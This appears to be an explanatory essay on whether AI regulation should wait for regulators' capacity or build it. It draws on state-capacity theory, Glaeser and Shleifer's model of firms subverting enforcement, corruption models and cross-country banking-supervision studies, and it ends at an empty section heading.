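# Should AI regulation wait for state capacity or help build it?

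## The question, and what state capacity means

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. Historical sociologists coined the term for a state's power to raise revenue, and other scholars later widened it to cover courts, public services and regulation. It now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) because governments are writing rules for advanced AI, and many of the bodies meant to enforce them are small, short of experts or exposed to industry pressure. Some people conclude that governments should delay the rules until regulators are ready, while others argue that regulators can only become ready by regulating.

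Governments can adopt AI rules quickly, but enforcement tends to come in stages. China's rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and places duties on the companies behind them, entered into force in August 2024. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Act's bans on certain practices applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, and that a further regulation in 2026 revised the dates for several duties on high-risk systems. The paper adds that the Act still depends on adequate capacity in the institutions that enforce it and on the completion of technical standards.

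A legislature can create a duty with one vote, but building an agency to enforce it means finding a budget, recruiting people whom AI companies also want to hire, and keeping them long enough to understand what they regulate.

### Where the idea comes from

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with anyone. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann's example of a ruler with only the first kind is the Red Queen, who could have anyone nearby beheaded but had trouble reaching people who were out of sight. Leaders of modern democracies have little despotic power, but their governments can tax wages before workers receive them. State capacity is a newer name for roughly what Mann called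 infrastructural power.

*What Is Governance?* (Fukuyama, 2013) builds on Mann and defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. It divides the quality of a bureaucracy into capacity, which consists of resources and the professionalism of the staff, and autonomy, which is freedom from detailed or contradictory instructions from politicians. Fukuyama argues that the right amount of autonomy depends on capacity. Competent professionals do better with a broad mandate and room for judgment, while an agency full of incompetent or self-dealing appointees needs tight rules. Too much autonomy does damage even in capable agencies, and Fukuyama gives the examples of the armed forces of Imperial Germany and Japan, which took over foreign policy from the politicians.

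On this account, raising capacity is always worth doing, but nobody can do it quickly, so in the short run a reformer should adjust autonomy to fit existing capacity. For a new AI regulator, that reasoning favours narrow and specific duties at first, with more discretion as the staff improve.

Economists came to the subject late, because their models usually assumed that a government could enforce whatever policy it chose. Besley and Persson (2009), in *State Capacity, Conflict and Development*, dropped that assumption. In their model a government picks a level of market support, *p* (enforcing contracts, for instance), but it cannot go above the legal capacity, π, that it inherited:

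0 ≤ *p* ≤ π

To raise the ceiling from π₁ in this period to π₂ in the next, the government must pay *L*(π₂ − π₁) now. *L* is convex, meaning that each extra unit of capacity added in a period costs more than the last, so building capacity in one period costs more than building the same amount over several. The government may also lose office before the benefits arrive.

Despite the cost, governments in the model invest more in state capacity when people put a higher value on public goods that everyone shares. War is the classic example. Besley and Persson's *The Origins of State Capacity* recounts that Britain first introduced an income tax in the budget of 1798, under the financial pressure of war with France.

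Two of the model's simplifications matter a good deal for AI. First, capacity in the model never wears out, whereas an inspector who learned to test the chatbots of 2023 needs new skills to test agents, which act through software tools over many steps. Second, capacity comes only from investment made in advance, so a government in the model cannot get better at enforcing rules through practice, or "learning by doing." Much of the argument about AI regulation is over whether real regulators can learn this way.

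### What a regulator needs

A single regulator's capacity consists of its information, expertise, legal authority, money and independence. *Technical capacity* means the staff, knowledge, data and tools a regulator needs to judge what firms are doing. It includes information and expertise but not legal authority, money or independence.

Regulators need information, but the developer of an AI model holds nearly all the evidence about it, including the training data, the internal test results and the record of what went wrong. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write documentation. Without such a duty, a regulator must rely on what the company chooses to publish.

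A regulator needs experts because documents don't help an office in which nobody can assess them. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, point out that a regulator can mandate transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent. Hiring experts is the obvious remedy, but it is hard. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that governments struggle to recruit technical specialists in general, that few fields have fiercer competition for talent than AI, and that the shortage is worst for expertise on agents. The paper's main concern is the EU's AI Office, a part of the European Commission with its staff spread over six units.

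Legal authority is the power to demand something and to punish a refusal. Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act lets the government issue guidance, request information and disclose matters publicly, but Prabhakar and colleagues note that it contains no penalties for private companies. Authority can also be split within one government, as in North Carolina. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance that covers the state, explains that the executive branch can set up inventories of AI systems and oversight teams on its own, but public enforcement and a right for individuals to sue need the legislature. Two bills with enforcement provisions have stalled in committee.

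How much of this happens depends on money. North Carolina's AI roadmap says the state will have to realign existing funding, and one person the researchers interviewed said officials had paced some commitments to match the available staff. Resources may also have mattered in South Korea. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of laws on misinformation, links a rise in apprehensions there during 2024 to a dedicated police task force set up around the same time. The timing suggests that the task force contributed to the rise but doesn't establish it.

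Independence is a regulator's ability to decide against the wishes of the firms it oversees or of politicians. An AI authority might want to block a product launch while the ministry that sets its budget is trying to persuade the same developer to build a data centre. The authority may have the documents, engineers and legal powers it needs and still not object. Fukuyama's concept of autonomy covers only independence from politicians, but a regulator also has to resist pressure from the industry.

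A state can be capable in most areas and still have little capacity to regulate AI. Fukuyama cites work on more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies that found "islands of excellence" a national average would hide. Skill at promoting AI also doesn't carry over to regulating it, since a government could promote AI well without having anyone who can inspect a model. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, describes the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore all building state capacity in response to the AI race, but this is capacity to produce AI by raising capital and data, mobilising industry, funding research networks and gathering intelligence on rivals.

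### What to hold back

Sequencing is the order in which an activity grows, rules on it are introduced, and the capacity to enforce them develops. What it means to "get the sequence right" depends on what is being held back.

A government could delay the activity, for instance by refusing to license the training of very large models until it has an agency able to inspect them. This would burden developers and people who would have used the models. It could instead delay the rule while the agency hires and studies, but companies would carry on as before and people could be harmed in the meantime. Or it could put the law into effect with whatever enforcers it has, in which case officials may misjudge the rules or fail to enforce them.

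"Capacity first" can be a demand to slow an industry down or an excuse for leaving it alone. These readings differ greatly for AI because it keeps changing while officials prepare. Prabhakar and colleagues cite a more than 280-fold fall in the cost of querying a model at a fixed level of performance between late 2022 and late 2024, and observe that falling costs leave governments less time to set up oversight.

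The debate over AI regulation centers on three strategies. Waiting means adding no new AI rules until harms are clear or regulators are competent. Preparing first means hiring staff, setting up information channels and creating legal powers now, while holding back restrictive rules. Regulating now means imposing binding duties through existing regulators and improving both over time. Only regulating now could slow the regulated activity, and only if the duties are strict enough.

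### Weak regulators and captured ones

Regulatory capture is the steering of a regulator towards the interests of the industry it oversees. Carpenter and Moss, who edited a book on the subject, use a stricter definition, quoted in full in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. Regulation must move "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and must do so "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

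That excludes many things that people call capture, such as a single soft decision, or an agency going easy on companies because its staff don't understand the product. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the columnist Gerald O'Driscoll called the US offshore drilling regulator "a rubber stamp for BP" and a striking example of capture. It may have been, but we would also expect a rubber stamp from an agency that could not evaluate a deep-water drilling plan.

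Weak and captured regulators both enforce very little, but for different reasons. A weak regulator lacks the expertise to judge the companies it oversees, while a captured one is unwilling to act against them. Extra engineers therefore help a weak regulator but do little for a captured one, and borrowing those engineers from the industry might make a captured regulator worse. In Mann's scheme, too, a state can have an excellent administration and still be an instrument of outside forces.

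Even a capable, honest regulator may not do the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is about overseeing AI research as AI systems take over more of it, distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight achieved, because an organisation may skip oversight out of negligence or to save money.

Some observers see state-level AI governance in the US as symbolic and attribute this to growth ambitions or vendors' influence, while others blame thin staffing. *Between Niti and Nyaya* accepts that capacity limits, growth politics and industry influence can contribute at once.

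Capture is harder to diagnose than to define. Carpenter admits in ProMarket that there are no agreed measurements or warning signs for identifying it, and that "the public interest" is itself hard to define. One suggestion is to infer the public interest from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works tolerably well for an agency with a detailed statute, but it offers little guidance on AI because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law.

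### Measuring capacity

The best-known numbers on state capacity come from the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which cover more than 200 economies from 1996 to 2024. One of the six indicators, Government Effectiveness, is a score based on perceptions. Its components, listed in the World Bank's *Government Effectiveness* (2025), include the efficiency of seaports, the quality of roads, satisfaction with rubbish collection and trust in local government. The component closest to technical regulation is about whether a safety monitoring system for air transport works in practice, and it comes from a source on African countries. No component concerns a regulator of software or AI.

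Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, defend using perceptions to measure governance. They argue that firms and households act on what they expect of the state, that corruption leaves little paper trail, and that governments find outside surveys harder to manipulate than official statistics. They concede that ideology and recent events can influence the answers, and that the scores are too coarse to attribute a change to any particular policy. A country could double the staff of its AI regulator without changing its score.

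Fukuyama rejects outcomes as a measure of state quality, partly because two states with equal regulatory capacity can get different results when one faces a society better organised to resist. An AI regulator facing a few rich companies with good lawyers could look worse than an equally able regulator with weaker opponents.

Indices built for AI mostly count what governments have written down. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, cover 135 countries but say they do not assess whether the measures work. On each policy topic, a framework can earn up to 16 points, and up to 12 of those depend on the type of document. An implementing body, a plan, a budget and monitoring are together worth one point, and for laws, the researchers do not collect data on the plan or the budget.

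Prabhakar and colleagues also limit themselves to what policies provide on paper, though they do look at whether the responsible institutions could implement them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gets a little closer to the workings of government, with 130 detailed indicators of readiness for frontier AI (the most capable models in existence at a given time), including a dedicated governance budget and official investigations into specific products. Like most of these exercises, though, it relies on public information, which makes governments that publish a lot look better.

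This leaves no agreed standard for when a regulator is adequate for AI. Banking has the Basel Committee's core principles, which provide a common standard for judging national supervisors. Without an equivalent for AI, a government that waits for its regulators to become competent, or prepares them first, can't tell when they are ready. If it regulates now and promises to improve its regulators over time, that promise is hard to check without measuring their capacity before and after. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* proposes a first step for misinformation law in an update due in mid-2027, which would record when each dedicated enforcement unit was created, its staff and budget, the number of cases it handles and their outcomes.

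## When an unenforceable rule is worse than no rule

Even without an agreed test of a competent regulator, we can work out whether a particular rule will bind a particular firm. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer 2001) provides a model for this. It argues that the United States moved much of its control of business from the courts to regulatory agencies between 1887 and 1917 because big companies had become too good at subverting the courts. The model also gives an argument for leaving an industry alone. If a firm can escape every penalty cheaply, a rule does not reduce the harm and adds the cost of escaping the penalties.

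### How a firm decides whether to comply

A firm of scale *S* (roughly how much it produces) can take a precaution that costs *C* per unit of output, or *SC* in total. The precaution lowers the chance of an accident from *P*₁ to *P*₂. An accident does damage of *D* per unit, or *SD* in total.

A firm that breaks the law can also spend money to avoid punishment, which Glaeser and Shleifer call subversion. This includes intimidation, smears, complaints to an official's superiors, delay and donations to political opponents. Every official has some reason to enforce the law, such as a career or a conscience, and the firm has to make enforcement painful enough to outweigh it. *X* is the least the firm must spend to do that. Officials with secure jobs and supportive bosses are expensive to subvert, so *X* is a reasonable proxy for a regulator's independence.

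Now suppose a regulator orders every firm to take the precaution, and catches a firm that skips it with probability *p*, which stands in for technical capacity. Skipping the precaution saves the firm *SC* but brings a fine *F* with probability *p*. The firm complies if *pF* is at least *SC*, so the smallest fine that works is *SC*/*p*. But a firm that faces a fine bigger than *X* will spend *X* instead. A workable fine has to fit between the two:

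*SC*/*p* ≤ *F* < *X*

A fine can work only if *X*/*S* is greater than *C*/*p*. If it is lower, raising the fine achieves nothing, because the firm never pays it. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that governments could save on policing by combining rare detection with very large penalties. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that such penalties mostly give people a reason to subvert them.

Courts can deal with the same accident in two ways. Under negligence, the firm pays after an accident, but only if it skipped the precaution. It therefore pays with probability *P*₁, and the smallest fine that works is *SC*/*P*₁. Under strict liability the firm pays after any accident, careful or not. Taking care then only lowers its chance of paying from *P*₁ to *P*₂, so the fine has to be at least *SC*/(*P*₁ − *P*₂). Glaeser and Shleifer assume that *p* is greater than *P*₁, meaning that a regulator notices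 a missing precaution more often than the missing precaution causes an accident. Given that assumption, the three thresholds for *X*/*S* line up as

*C*/*p* < *C*/*P*₁ < *C*/(*P*₁ − *P*₂)

Regulation is the hardest of the three to subvert because its fines are small and frequent. Its drawback is that it is crude. For some share of firms, which the paper writes as π_α, the precaution makes no difference, and the regulator can't tell which firms those are, so all of them have to buy it. Regulation therefore beats doing nothing only if

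*D* > *C* / ((1 − π_α)(*P*₁ − *P*₂))

Strict liability avoids this waste, since a firm that knows the precaution is useless won't take it. Negligence avoids it too if those firms have few enough accidents. So strict liability or negligence is preferable wherever the courts can enforce the fine. Where they can't, regulation is better if the damage is serious enough, and otherwise it is better to do nothing.

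### Four firms and one regulator

Let *C* = 1, *p* = 0.5, *P*₁ = 0.1, *P*₂ = 0.05 and *X* = 300. The thresholds for *X*/*S* are then 2 for regulation, 10 for negligence and 20 for strict liability. The table gives the smallest fine that would make each of four firms take the precaution. A fine works only if it is below 300.

| Scale of firm | *X*/*S* | Fine under regulation | Fine under negligence | Fine under strict liability | What can bind the firm |
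|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 200 | Strict liability, and the other two |
| 25 | 12 | 50 | 250 | 500 | Negligence or regulation |
| 100 | 3 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Regulation only |
| 200 | 1.5 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Nothing |

Suppose *D* is 30 and the precaution helps every firm, so regulation is worthwhile if *D* exceeds 20. With no rule, the firm of scale 200 causes expected damage of 0.1 × 200 × 30 = 600. If the firm can escape the rule, the damage is still 600, but half the time the regulator catches the firm and the firm spends 300 on subversion. The expected total is then 750, which is worse than having no rule. If the firm complied, the damage would fall to 300 and the precaution would cost 200, for a total of 500, which is better than having no rule.

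Whether subversion is a loss to society depends on its form. A bribe moves money from a firm to an official, whereas years of litigation use up the time of people who could be doing something else. Glaeser and Shleifer count everything a firm spends on subversion (*X*) as waste, but concede that their model fits intimidation and legal tactics better than bribery.

### Better detection and cheaper duties

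If the regulator raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.8, perhaps by hiring people who know what to look for, the threshold for regulation drops from 2 to 1.25. The firm of scale 200, whose ratio is 1.5, can then be regulated again. The smallest fine that works on it is now 250, less than the 300 it would cost the firm to escape.

The largest firm that a regulator can bind has a scale of *pX*/*C*, which is 150 at the lower detection rate and 240 at the higher one. Since *p* can't exceed 1, expertise alone can't raise this regulator's limit above 300. Hiring more engineers therefore won't let it bind a firm of scale 400, and it needs more independence, a cheaper duty or a smaller firm to regulate.

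Better detection also does some damage at first. Until *p* reaches two-thirds, the firm of scale 200 still escapes every time, and improving detection only makes it spend money on escaping more often. The expected waste is 30 when *p* is 0.1, 150 when *p* is 0.5 and close to 200 just short of two-thirds. A regulator who detects violations but can't punish them therefore costs more than one who detects none. This is a decent argument for preparing first, provided that officials can learn to detect violations without a rule to enforce.

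Cost matters as much as detection. If the duty costs 0.1 per unit instead of 1, and *p* is back at 0.5, the threshold for regulation falls to 0.2 and the regulator can bind firms up to a scale of 1,500. *P*₁ and *P*₂ don't appear in *C*/*p*, so a cheap duty is enforceable even if it does little good. But a duty that costs 0.1 and lowers the chance of an accident from 0.1 to 0.095 is worth imposing only if the damage exceeds 20, as with the original precaution.

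This favours a disclosure duty, which requires firms to publish or report information without limiting what they may do. Filing a document is cheap, but *C* includes everything that compliance costs the firm. A duty to publish a test result that would scare off customers may therefore be expensive, and a company could have good reason to fight it.

A government can also weaken a rule it cannot enforce instead of dropping it. *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption* (Immordino and Pagano 2003) models standards that vary by degree. A firm in the model obeys only if compliance costs no more than the chance of detection times the largest penalty the state can impose. A well-meaning government with corrupt enforcers should therefore set a lower standard, and a richer government, which can pay for more enforcement, should set a higher one. The paper finds this pattern in international data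 on environmental rules, which are stricter in richer countries and looser in more corrupt ones. Governments may be matching rules to enforcement, but the same pattern would appear if polluters in corrupt countries were buying lax rules.

### Cases for and against doing nothing

Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that where judges and regulators are easy to intimidate or bribe, the best policy is to leave even badly functioning markets alone. Their main example is Russia's anti-monopoly commission, which the government set up in 1992 under pressure from Western donors. The commission could not stand up to large enterprises and didn't try. Instead, its officials drew up lists of small firms, such as bakeries, that might abuse their position in a local market, and the owners often had to pay bribes to get off the lists.

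In the model, an unenforceable rule is wasteful, but it costs only the firm that evades it. The result in Russia was worse because officials could use the rule to demand payments, and the burden fell on businesses too small to fight back.

Glaeser and Shleifer's other comparison points the other way. In the 1990s, the Czech Republic left its securities markets largely to the courts, while Poland, at a similar level of income, copied the strict American securities laws and created an independent commission to enforce them. The Czech market collapsed amid widespread fraud, and the Polish one grew quickly. A comparison of two countries can't settle much, since they also differed in other ways, but Poland was not a rich state with a long record of financial regulation when it chose the stricter path.

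Better evidence comes from US water regulation. *Securing Property Rights* (Behrer, Glaeser and colleagues, 2021) argues that powerful firms can influence rulings on disputed facts far more easily than rulings on plain ones. Experts can disagree about how much harm a discharge did to the farms downstream, so a judge who favors the polluter can award no damages and get away with it. Whether a factory has installed a particular filter is harder to misrepresent. The US Clean Water Act of 1972 relied on plain facts of this kind, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) specified a technology for each industry and checked that plants had adopted it. Using water quality data from before and after the Act, the paper found that the Act made rivers cleaner, with a larger effect in more corrupt states.

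Corrupt places gained the most here, although a quick reading of the model suggests they should be the last to regulate. This may be because a plain rule is hard to subvert even where officials are weak, or because the EPA is a federal agency, so the corrupt states had an outside enforcer. Katherine Grooms studied what happened when the federal government handed the Act's enforcement over to the states. Her abstract, reproduced in Lewis (2015), *Unnatural*, reports little change overall but a large fall in the violation rate in states with a long history of corruption. Plants in those states may have cleaned up, but it seems at least as likely that inspectors there stopped recording violations.

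This suggests that early AI rules should require things an outsider can check, such as filing a report by a deadline or running a named test before release. A company with good lawyers can dispute a standard like "the model must be reasonably safe" for years.

### When some corruption is worth it

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, every official costs the same to subvert, so a rule either works on a firm or fails completely. Acemoglu and Verdier's *The Choice between Market Failures and Corruption* (2000) allows officials to differ, which makes the result less all-or-nothing.

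In their model every business produces *y* and can adopt a clean technology at a cost of *e*. Each clean business creates a benefit β that is spread over everybody, so nobody goes clean voluntarily. The government can hire inspectors to tax dirty businesses and subsidise clean ones, but every inspector is one person fewer running a business. If the inspectors are honest, intervention pays when

β > *e* + √(*ye*)

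With *y* = 9 and *e* = 1, that means β above 4, and a quarter of the population ends up inspecting.

Suppose inspectors can take bribes, and the government catches a corrupt inspector with probability *q* and takes away all of the inspector's income. To keep inspectors honest, it must pay them at least (1 − *q*)/*q* times the bribe on offer, which is three times the bribe if *q* is 0.25. In the example, assuming an inspector can extract everything at stake, β now has to exceed 5 for intervention to be worthwhile, and the share of inspectors rises to 31%. A problem with β of 4.5 is therefore worth correcting only if inspectors can't be bribed.

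The number of inspectors rises because having more of them makes corruption cheaper to prevent. When there are many inspectors, each business expects a visit, so a small fine is enough to make it comply. Small fines lead to small bribes, so it costs little to keep inspectors honest. Similarly, in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, frequent detection with modest fines holds up better than rare detection with huge ones.

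Next, suppose that one inspector in ten is good at hiding bribes, and that the government catches those inspectors only 10% of the time. Keeping them honest would take a wage of nine times the bribe. In the example the government can't raise enough money to pay that wage and still get anyone to go clean, so corruption-free intervention is useless however large β is. But if the government pays only enough to keep the other nine honest and lets the tenth take bribes, intervention is worthwhile once β exceeds 5.4. Acemoglu and Verdier conclude that corruption in a programme doesn't prove that the programme does harm, because the corruption may have to be tolerated to correct something worse.

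This holds only if dishonest inspectors are a minority and the problem is serious. If all the inspectors take bribes, a business pays the same whether it is clean or dirty, and the intervention achieves nothing. Acemoglu and Verdier think that occasional corruption in rich countries' defence procurement meets these conditions, and that the Philippines under Marcos did not. They also assume that the government wants to maximise social welfare, which is doubtful when politicians are courting the industry they regulate.

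### What the models hold fixed

In both models, officials never get better at their jobs. Glaeser and Shleifer take *p* and *X* as given, though they admit in their conclusion that "law and order does not come from nowhere". Laws can raise the cost of subversion by improving enforcement or by making particular tricks harder. A model with a single period can't show whether officials also learn by doing.

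The example shows how much learning would be needed. Imposing the unenforceable rule on the firm of scale 200 wastes 150 a year, while an enforceable rule would save 100 a year. If one year of failed enforcement raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.8, the savings would exceed the first year's loss after two more years. If *p* never improved, the government would lose 150 every year.

*X* can also fall. *Securing Property Rights* (Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shleifer, 2016), an earlier draft of the work on rivers, models firms that can invest in their power to subvert enforcement, and finds that this strengthens the case for blunt prohibitions over compensation. It also reports a survey covering 102 countries that asked what would happen if the authorities told a factory it was polluting a river illegally. In the average country, 63.9% of people expected the factory to bribe or influence its way out, or expected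 nothing to happen. The survey measured expectations, not what factories did, but the results suggest that *X* is low in much of the world.

Glaeser and Shleifer's thresholds also don't match their account of when firms pay for subversion. They describe a firm that buys its power to intimidate in advance, but their thresholds compare *X* with the fine, which is the choice facing a firm that pays only after the regulator catches it. A firm that had to pay in advance would compare *X* with the cost of complying, and with a large enough fine it would obey whenever *X*/*S* exceeded *C*. The detection rate would no longer matter, and even the firm of scale 200 would comply. But a legal and lobbying department built in advance works against every rule at once, so the firm would weigh its cost against the combined cost of all the firm's duties. A company might comply with each of five rules if it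 faced them separately, yet still find it worthwhile to build a department to defeat all five.

Regulation's advantage over the courts depends on *p* being larger than *P*₁. If a regulator has so little expertise that *p* is only 0.05, the threshold for regulation in the example rises to 20, and negligence suits, whose threshold is 10, become easier to enforce. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, an article in the journal Public Choice, makes the broader objection that firms can subvert both courts and regulators, so which is better depends on how the particular institution works. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that industries capture regulators too, and their journal version (2003) adds the option of using litigation and regulation together.

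For rare disasters, though, liability requires much larger fines. If the precaution cuts the chance of an accident from 0.001 to 0.0005, the threshold becomes 1,000 for negligence and 2,000 for strict liability. Under strict liability, a firm of scale 10 would then spend 10 on safety only if it faced a fine of 20,000. Few companies could pay a fine so large relative to their size, and money doesn't compensate people who have died. So if the worry about frontier AI is a rare catastrophe, lawsuits afterwards are a poor deterrent, and checking precautions beforehand is the only one of the three methods with much chance of working.

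The argument for doing nothing also weakens as the potential harm grows, because a failed rule wastes the same amount however bad the accident would be. Officials may not know whether their *p* is 0.5 or 0.8, since capacity is poorly measured. With *D* at 30, imposing the rule on the firm of scale 200 gains 100 if it works and loses 150 if it fails, so they should be at least 60% confident before trying. With *D* at 3,000, the gain is 29,800 and the loss is still 150, so they need only about 0.5% confidence. Someone who expects AI to do modest harm can reasonably worry about unenforceable rules, but someone who expects a catastrophe should worry much less, unless the failed rule does damage of its own, as the Russian one did.

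Finally, large companies have an advantage in the model, which matters for AI. Subverting the law costs a firm the same amount whatever its size, so a bigger firm pays less per unit to escape the law and has an extra reason to grow. Glaeser and Shleifer use this to explain the Progressive Era. In 1888 Charles Eliot observed that a modest Boston railroad had three times as many employees as the state of Massachusetts. Reformers responded partly by creating a professional civil service, to make officials harder to subvert, and partly by breaking up the trusts.

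On this account, the large companies that build frontier models should be among the hardest firms for their small regulators to bind, because precautions are assumed to cost more as a firm grows. That assumption doesn't fit testing a model before release, which costs roughly the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million will use it. A duty to test should be, if anything, easier to enforce against a giant than against a start-up, relative to each firm's resources. The assumption does fit delaying a release, which costs a company in proportion to the sales it gives up, and those are highest for the companies with the most to spend on resisting.

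## Evidence from banking: freeing banks and empowering supervisors

Models can show when a weak regulator does harm, but not how often it happens. Banking provides some evidence, because many governments freed their banks from tight controls from the 1970s onward, and the quality of bank supervision varied widely. Economists who compared countries found that banking crises became more likely after governments freed banks, especially where law enforcement was weak. They also found that giving supervisors more legal power didn't make bank lending more honest. The first finding is a reason not to let an industry grow before anyone can oversee it, and the second is a reason not to expect much from a supervisor that gains new powers and nothing else.

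### Freeing banks before supervisors were ready

Governments that control banks tightly usually cap the interest banks can charge. Under a cap, a bank can't charge a risky borrower enough to cover the risk, so it doesn't make the loan. Removing the cap makes risky loans worthwhile for banks, which is partly the purpose, since some risky projects deserve funding. But limited liability and government guarantees protect bankers from some of their losses, so they may take more risk than is good for everyone else.

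Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (1998), in *Financial Liberalization and Financial Fragility*, tested whether financial liberalisation leads to banking crises, using data on 53 countries from 1980 to 1995. They counted a country as liberalised from the first year it freed some interest rates. They counted an episode as a banking crisis if bad assets exceeded 10% of the banking system's total assets, a rescue cost at least 2% of GDP, banks were nationalised on a large scale, or there were widespread bank runs or emergency measures such as deposit freezes.

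They used a logit model, which relates the odds of a crisis to several factors at once:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *b* × *liberalised* + other factors

*P* is the probability that a crisis begins in a given country and year, and *liberalised* is 1 or 0. The other factors include economic growth, inflation, real interest rates and income per head. The estimate of *b* was 1.761 (standard error 0.634), so liberalisation multiplied the odds of a crisis by about 5.8. The table shows the effect in five countries in the year their crises began.

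| Country and year | Predicted chance of a crisis | Predicted chance without liberalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1981 | 17.4% | 3.5% |
| Finland, 1991 | 11.9% | 2.3% |
| Kenya, 1993 | 41.2% | 10.8% |
| Mexico, 1994 | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| United States, 1980 | 45.9% | 12.6% |

The danger appeared with a delay. When Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache counted only the first three years after liberalisation, the coefficient fell to 0.488 and was statistically insignificant. With the first five years, it was 0.892 and significant. Part of the delay may come from counting from the first step of liberalisation, since many countries freed their interest rates gradually. Still, a few quiet years after an industry takes off are poor evidence that it can do without oversight, and this is a problem for the argument that regulators should wait until harms are clear.

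The effect also depended on institutions. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache let it vary with a country's "law and order" score, which runs from 0 to 6, and the coefficient became 1.770 − 0.405 × the score. Liberalisation multiplied the odds of a crisis by about 5.9 in a country scoring 0 and by 1.7 in one scoring 3, but roughly halved them in one scoring 6. This part of the analysis included only 22 crises. Low corruption and good contract enforcement helped too, while a measure of bureaucratic delay made no significant difference.

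These scores measure how well a state enforces its laws in general, not how well it supervises banks, so the study can't show directly that better supervisors prevented crises. A government might also free interest rates because its banks are already in trouble. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache controlled for the state of the economy and allowed each country its own baseline risk, which left the coefficient at 1.962 but significant only at the 10% level. The link looks fairly sturdy, but the governments in the study chose when to liberalise.

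In explaining why newly freed banks are vulnerable, they remark that bankers learn to judge risky borrowers, and supervisors learn to oversee banks, only gradually, through "learning-by-doing". They don't test this, but if it is right, a government can't fully prepare its supervisors before it frees the banks, because supervisors in a tightly controlled system have few risky loans to practise on.

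### Giving supervisors more power

International bodies responded to banking crises partly by urging countries to create powerful supervisors. In *Bank Supervision and Corruption in Lending*, Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2005) studied whether such supervisors make lending more honest. They used a 1999 survey in which more than 2,500 firms in 37 countries rated how much of an obstacle corrupt bank officials were to their business, from 1 (no obstacle) to 4 (a major obstacle). The average rating was 1.03 in Canada and 3.14 in Thailand. They compared the ratings with an index of supervisory power based on 14 yes-or-no questions about what a supervisor may do, such as replace a bank's managers or suspend its dividends.

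Firms in countries with more powerful supervisors reported more corruption. The predicted share of firms calling corruption a major obstacle was 6.8% at the 25th percentile of supervisory power and 9.2% at the 75th. One possible reason is that a supervisor who can remove a bank's managers can also pressure them to lend to political friends, much as Russia's anti-monopoly officials used their lists to extract payments.

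The link became insignificant, however, once Beck and colleagues controlled for national corruption, the rule of law or government effectiveness. Countries with poor institutions tend to give their supervisors sweeping powers, so the original comparison may have reflected the effect of the institutions rather than the powers. The study therefore doesn't establish that empowering a weak supervisor makes lending more corrupt. But more power was never associated with significantly less corruption either, even in countries with strong institutions.

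Beck and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of supervisory policy with instrumental variables, which are factors that should influence the outcome only through the policy. They used a country's latitude, its ethnic diversity and how long it had been independent, and again found that greater supervisory power went with more corruption. It's hard to put much weight on this result. They chose latitude because geography shaped the institutions European colonisers built, and those institutions could affect corruption in many ways unrelated to bank supervision.

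The index measures a supervisor's legal authority, not its staff, skill or budget. Singapore, whose government few people would call weak, had the lowest score in the sample, and the United States had the highest. So the study provides little evidence about the effects of giving a supervisor more expertise or independence. It mainly shows that writing more powers into the law is no substitute for them.

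Beck and colleagues found better results for disclosure, using a second index of rules that help outsiders watch banks. It includes audit requirements, legal liability for directors who publish false information, and the absence of deposit insurance, since insured depositors have less reason to pay attention. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile on this index cut the predicted share of firms reporting corruption as a major obstacle from 11.1% to 4.9%. The effect remained after controlling for national institutions, but it was clearly present only in the 22 countries with the strongest rule of law. In the other 15 it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

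So a disclosure duty, even one that a weak regulator can enforce, changes a bank's behaviour only if somebody can act on the information, for example by suing. Where courts are weak, banks may hand over the documents and change very little.

*Bank Regulation and Supervision* (Barth, Caprio and Levine, 2002) found much the same pattern across 107 countries. Supervisors' power and independence were not robustly linked to bank development, efficiency or the likelihood of a crisis. Powerful supervisors also did not offset the extra crises associated with generous deposit insurance. Rules that encouraged private monitoring were associated with more bank credit, lower margins and fewer bad loans, but not with fewer crises. Disclosure may therefore do more to improve everyday honesty and efficiency than to prevent disasters, which are the main worry of people concerned about frontier AI.

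In the same data, countries whose supervisors stayed in the job longer had more developed banking systems. Their experience may be the reason, or richer and calmer countries may find it easier to keep supervisors.

Barth and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. They had one snapshot of each country's rules, mostly from 1999, to explain crises that had often happened earlier. A crisis can lead a government to strengthen its supervisor, which would make strong supervisors look ineffective or even harmful. The survey also recorded rules on paper, and they concede that they lacked detail on how countries implemented them. Because so many policies move together, it is hard to separate their effects with a regression on about a hundred countries. A finding of "no robust link" in such data is therefore weak evidence that supervision makes no difference.

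### Losing examiners while the rules stayed the same

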